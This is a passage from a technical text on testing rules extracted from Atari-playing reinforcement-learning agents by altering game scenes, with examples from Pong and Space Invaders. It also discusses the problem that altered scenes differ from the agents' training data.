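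If the policy gives each action a probability, testers should record the probabilities too, because when the probability of jumping rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the most likely action changes but the rule gains hardly any support. If the network receives several frames at once, as Atari agents usually do, the change has to appear in all of them. Otherwise the network may respond to the paddle's apparent leap across the screen. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not suit repeated changes to the scene for agents with a memory, which can carry over what they saw earlier.

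### Scenes unlike the training data

The main objection to these tests is that the altered scenes may be unlike anything the network saw in training, so its actions in them may reveal little about how it decides in ordinary scenes. Atrey and colleagues make a similar point about saliency methods that blur or mask pixels, since no game state could produce such images. Changing the game state and letting the program draw the picture avoids that problem, but the picture may still be new to the network, as with Pong without a visible opponent.

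A scene that looks easy or ordinary to a person can still be hard for a network. In Space Invaders, Blüml and colleagues moved the protective shields sideways by one pixel, a change that people often don't notice. DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314, although PPO's did not fall. So a network can fail after a tiny change for reasons unrelated to the rule under test.

The objection can't be removed completely, because scenes that separate two closely linked features are bound to be rare or absent in the training data. But the experimenter can choose changes that are small and physically possible. In the Unity scene, moving a platform's edge slightly nearer is a less drastic change than removing a cylinder. In Pong, the opponent normally lags a little behind the ball, so the experimenter can start with a gap that occurs in ordinary games and widen it gradually.

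The direction of the agent's response also helps distinguish following the opponent from reacting to a strange picture. Suppose the agent's paddle is level with the ball, and the experimenter moves only the opponent's paddle, by two pixels, then four, then eight. If the agent follows the opponent, it should move up when the opponent's paddle is higher than its own and down when it is lower, more reliably as the gap grows. We would not expect this pattern if the agent were only reacting to a strange picture. It might instead stay still, or move in the same direction whatever the experimenter does. Either response would be evidence against the tree's rule in those scenes, but would not show that the rule is wrong in ordinary play.
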